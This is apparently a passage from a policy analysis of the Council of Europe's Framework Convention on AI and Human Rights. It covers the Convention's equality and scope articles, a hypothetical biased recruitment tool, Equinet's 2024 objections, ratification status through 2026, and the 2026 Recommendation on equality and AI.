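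For EU countries, much will probably depend on how they enforce the AI Act. In *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination*, Shrishak and Pénicaud (2025) advise equality bodies to use their powers over complaints, inquiries and litigation alongside data protection and market surveillance authorities. They also cite two 2024 EU directives that set minimum standards for equality bodies' independence, resources and powers. These directives supply some of the guarantees that Equinet had sought, but they do not help equality bodies in countries where EU law does not apply.

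If the EU joined the Convention, this could also affect who speaks in the Conference. In June 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* recommended that the EU conclude the Convention. According to the text on EU Monitor, a website that tracks EU legislation, the Commission would represent the EU in the Conference and, if the EU received 27 votes, would cast them after coordinating with the member states. National supervisors from EU countries would then probably have to influence the Conference through that coordination in Brussels.

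## Equality, private companies and national security in the final text

The authorities that supervise the Convention can enforce only the obligations it contains. The most important obligations for equality bodies are in Articles 10 and 17, and Article 3 determines whose AI systems these obligations cover.

### What the equality articles require

The Council of Europe (2024) devoted Article 10 of the final text to equality and non-discrimination. Its first paragraph obliges each Party to adopt or maintain measures so that activities involving AI respect equality, including gender equality, and the prohibition of discrimination. The obligation applies from a system's design through its retirement, but only "as provided under applicable international and domestic law".

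Those last words tie the obligation to law that already binds the Party. The Council of Europe (2024) confirms in its explanatory report that the treaty is not meant to create new human rights, and that a Party may comply by keeping its existing laws. For an EU country, these include the directives against race, sex and employment discrimination. This paragraph would not require a country to ban age discrimination by banks if its laws and treaties do not already do so.

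The paragraph still requires Parties to check whether their discrimination law works for AI. The Council of Europe expects them to consider how bias enters a system, for example through developers' stereotypes, unrepresentative data, or staff who trust the system's results over their own judgement.

Under Article 10's second paragraph, each Party undertakes to adopt or maintain measures "aimed at overcoming inequalities" so that outcomes are fair, just and equitable. According to the Council of Europe, Parties should therefore do more than forbid treating someone less favourably without good reason. They should also tackle structural and historical inequalities and, where appropriate, listen to the people affected. A government might, for instance, test benefits software for its effects on a minority that earlier policies disadvantaged, without waiting for a court to find discrimination.

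Article 10 comes closest to the equality duties that Equinet requested in 2021, but it places the obligation on the state, whereas Equinet wanted to place it on the organisations that develop and use AI. The article names no particular measure. A Party could comply by introducing an equality duty for employers, but it can also rely on existing legal frameworks.

Article 17 requires Parties to carry out the Convention without discrimination on any ground, in accordance with their international human rights obligations. A complaints procedure that excluded people because of their ethnicity would breach this article. The prohibited grounds may vary somewhat between Parties because they are bound by different human rights treaties.

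Equinet (2024) called equality a "cornerstone" of the Convention, citing its place in two chapters, and did not object to either article. No published record links Equinet to the wording of these articles. The December 2023 draft, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, shows that negotiators were still choosing between "children" and "girls" in a preamble passage on empowerment, but it does not identify who proposed either word. The explanatory report puts the number of civil society and industry observers at 68 but does not attribute any equality provision to them.

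### Which activities the Convention covers

Article 3 is easiest to follow by starting with the exclusions:

1. National defence is outside the Convention.
2. A Party does not have to apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whether an agency or a private contractor carries them out.
3. Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is also excluded, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
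4. For everything else, a Party must apply the Convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a company that runs a benefits system under a government contract.
5. For other private actors, a Party must address the risks and impacts of their AI activities, but it can choose how.

When it signs or ratifies, a Party states in a declaration whether it will apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI, which include Article 10, or take "other appropriate measures". These measures need not include new legislation. The Council of Europe says that administrative and even voluntary measures may be enough.

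The other measures must conform with the Convention's object and purpose, and a Party may not use them to reduce its other international obligations on human rights. The drafters expected Parties choosing other measures to develop their approach over time. However, a Party can amend its declaration at any time, and Article 3 does not prevent it from switching from full application to the looser option.

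### A hypothetical recruitment tool

Suppose a private company uses software to rank job applicants. Two hundred men and two hundred women with similar qualifications apply. The software shortlists 60 men but only 30 women because it marks down career breaks, which are more common among the women. One rejected applicant suspects the software treated her unfairly.

If her country has chosen to apply Chapters II to VI to private companies, it must have measures to ensure that the company's use of the software respects equality, and rules for identifying, monitoring and reducing the risks. If the software significantly affects her rights and substantially informed the decision, she should be able to complain to a competent authority and get enough information to contest her rejection. The Convention binds the state rather than the company, so she would normally rely on the national laws that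 put these obligations into effect.

If a country has chosen "other appropriate measures", it must still address the risk of biased recruitment. It might publish guidance for employers, encourage voluntary audits of recruitment software, and rely on its ordinary discrimination law for individual cases. A job applicant might then have no specific right to information about the software, and an employer could ignore the guidance without penalty.

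In an EU country, she would have a claim under either option. The EU's directive on gender equality in employment covers private employers and prohibits indirect discrimination. A seemingly neutral criterion that puts women at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Once she presents facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate.

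She would mainly struggle to obtain those facts, because she knows she was rejected but not that the software shortlisted twice as many men. The Convention would therefore help her most through its rules on information and monitoring, but a country can avoid applying these in full to private employers.

### Equinet's objections in March 2024

The CAI approved the text on 14 March 2024, the last day of its 10th plenary. Equinet delivered a statement of concern that day and followed it with written observations on 15 March.

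In these observations, Equinet welcomed a binding treaty and acknowledged that changing the text so late would be hard. But it listed six omissions that risked "calling into question the added value" of the Convention. One was independent and robust oversight. The final articles kept the general principle but dropped most of the powers that Equinet and ENNHRI had requested. The other five compare with the final text as follows.

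| What Equinet found missing | What the Convention contains | Is the objection justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Full consistency of private-sector AI with human rights | A duty to address private-sector risks, with a choice of measures (Article 3) | Largely |
| Strict conditions for national security exceptions | An exemption, with the understanding that states respect international law (Article 3) | Largely |
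| Clear criteria for bans | A duty to assess whether a ban or moratorium is needed (Article 16) | Yes |
| Regular involvement of affected people and civil society | Public consultation "as appropriate" (Article 19) and consideration of affected people's views "where appropriate" (Article 16) | Partly |
| An effective way to contest AI outcomes and uses | Information for contesting decisions, and a right to complain (Article 14) | Only in part |

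Equinet wanted the treaty to treat national security as Convention 108+ does. A state could then depart from the treaty only if its law allowed this, the exception respected the essence of the right, and the measure was necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. The explanatory report includes nearly the same conditions, but as requirements of other applicable human rights treaties, not as conditions for using the exemption in Article 3.

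Equinet's proposal would have kept an intelligence agency's facial recognition system within the Convention and required the government to justify each exception. Article 3 instead lets the government leave the system outside the Convention altogether, including its rules on documentation and oversight. The agency must still respect the European Convention on Human Rights if its country is bound by it, and the exemption does not cover ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. A system with both civilian and security uses also remains covered when its intended use is unrelated to national security.

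The Convention does not prohibit any particular use of AI, so Equinet's complaint that it lacks "red lines" is accurate. Under Article 16, each Party decides which uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and whether they call for a ban, a moratorium or something else. Two Parties could reach opposite conclusions about facial recognition in public spaces and both comply.

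The articles on participation have more substance than Equinet's list suggests. The Council of Europe mentions consulting people through surveys, citizen juries and public hearings, and recommends telling participants what became of their views. Governments still choose the subjects and frequency of consultations, so the Convention does not guarantee the regular involvement that Equinet wanted.

Equinet was least convincing on the ability to contest outcomes. Under Article 14, affected people must have enough information to contest a decision made or substantially informed by AI and, where relevant and appropriate, the use of the system itself. They must also have an effective way to complain. Equinet could still reasonably object to the qualifications, since Parties decide what counts as a "significant" effect on rights or a "substantially informed" decision, and remedies need only be available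 as far as a Party's international obligations require them. A person rejected by a private company may also fall outside Article 14 because of her country's declaration.

### Had CAHAI already agreed to these elements?

Equinet described the missing elements as "already agreed upon in CAHAI and approved by the Committee of Ministers". This is true of some of them at most. Equinet could fairly say that the negotiators had weakened or qualified CAHAI's recommendations on private companies, remedies and human review.

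The claim does not fit national security, because CAHAI had left that question open. CAHAI's support for bans was conditional and lacked the unambiguous criteria that Equinet wanted. According to the Council of Europe, the Committee of Ministers had "taken note" of the document before instructing the CAI to negotiate. This was not approval in the sense Equinet suggested, because taking note does not commit governments to each recommendation, so the negotiators could depart from them.

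### How the committee recorded the objections

Equinet asked for the plenary report to state explicitly that it had submitted its observations. The report, dated 2 September 2024, does not. It records that ENNHRI made a statement, which the Center for AI and Digital Policy joined and Equinet "partly joined", and that the CAI took note of it. The statement expressed concerns about the contents of the draft and how the committee had examined it.

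Equinet's request was thus only partly met, because its name appears beside the objections but its own observations and six points are missing. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2024), dated 14 March, does not mention the objections. The French version of the report, the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2024), links to the statement on ENNHRI's website but not to Equinet's document.

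Neither language version specifies which part Equinet joined. It may have supported the criticism of the text but not the criticism of the procedure. This is only an inference from its observations, in which Equinet thanks the Drafting Group for considering the safeguards and does not complain about how the CAI had worked. Equinet also says it delivered a statement, but it is unclear whether this was a separate speech or its partial support for ENNHRI.

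The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), which belongs to both networks, wrote to Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment on 16 May, the day before ministers were due to adopt the treaty. IHREC's *Letter to DETE on AI Convention* cited ENNHRI's statement and the "important suggested amendments" of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly.

### The case for the compromise

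The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), made up of national parliamentarians, shared Equinet's main concern about companies. In April 2024 it warmly welcomed the treaty but regretted that the text did not cover public and private actors equally. It asked member states to make up for this by declaring, when they ratified, that the Convention's principles and obligations applied fully to private actors, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. The ministers kept the choice that Article 3 gives states.

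The negotiators had reasons for leaving governments so much room. At the start of the March plenary, the Chair, Thomas Schneider, argued that growing pressure on human rights and democracy made a comprehensive agreement crucial, and asked delegations to be flexible. The Council of Europe cites the variety of AI's uses and the differences between legal systems that also shaped the oversight article. For example, a country that already regulates employers through discrimination law may not need a separate AI statute.

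In its 2024 proposal to sign the treaty, the European Commission said its aims for the negotiations included making the treaty compatible with EU law and giving it international reach. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova attributes the treaty's treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it.

The compromise does not lower existing standards. Article 21 preserves people's rights under other laws and treaties, and Article 22 lets Parties give more protection than the Convention requires. The weaker private-sector clause therefore does not reduce what the equality directives require of companies in EU countries. If a country with few rules for companies joins the Convention, even a loose obligation to address the risks from companies' AI systems may be an improvement.

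The argument is less persuasive as a reason to let every Party choose, because Council of Europe members can also use the looser option, even though the European Convention on Human Rights already binds them. Ukraine, a member, has done so. A stricter rule for member states alone would have answered more of Equinet's objection, but it would also have created two classes of Party within one treaty.

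### Adoption, signatures and ratification

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. Eunews (2024) lists the first ten signatories as Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Norway, Moldova, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU. When Albania signed on 15 June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) put the number of signatories at 21.

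Signing does not bind a country to the treaty. The European Parliament consented in 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU then ratified the treaty on 15 May, during a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it enters into force on the first day of the following month. The EU's ratification counts only towards the five. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), published for the anniversary in September, calls the EU the first Party and describes Switzerland's ratification as still a subject for discussion. Even if the fifth ratification had come that month, the Convention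 could not have entered into force before 1 January 2027. In December 2026 it is therefore not yet in force and does not yet bind the EU.

Few signatories have said how they will treat private companies. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, shows that Uruguay, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia and Albania signed without a declaration, which they can still make when they ratify. It also shows that Ukraine declared on signing in May 2025 that it would take "other appropriate measures" for private entities. The EU made its declaration on private actors when it ratified. Companies in the EU remain subject to EU discrimination law under either option.

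### The 2026 Recommendation on equality and AI

In March 2026 the Committee of Ministers adopted Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence. It is addressed to the Council of Europe's member states and, unlike the Convention, is not legally binding.

According to the Council of the European Union, the expert committee that drafted it had four members from the Gender Equality Commission, four from the steering committee on anti-discrimination and six independent experts, each with one vote. Equinet's documented part was a briefing to the committee in February 2025 on the technical standards being developed for the EU's AI Act.

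The drafting committee dealt with proxy discrimination, which Article 10 does not mention. In proxy discrimination, a system uses a seemingly neutral feature that is closely linked to a protected characteristic. The career breaks in the recruitment example could be such a feature. The Council of Europe records that the experts thought proxy discrimination could be either direct or indirect, and chose broad language for the draft. The distinction matters in court because EU law allows an employer to justify indirect discrimination much more readily than direct discrimination.
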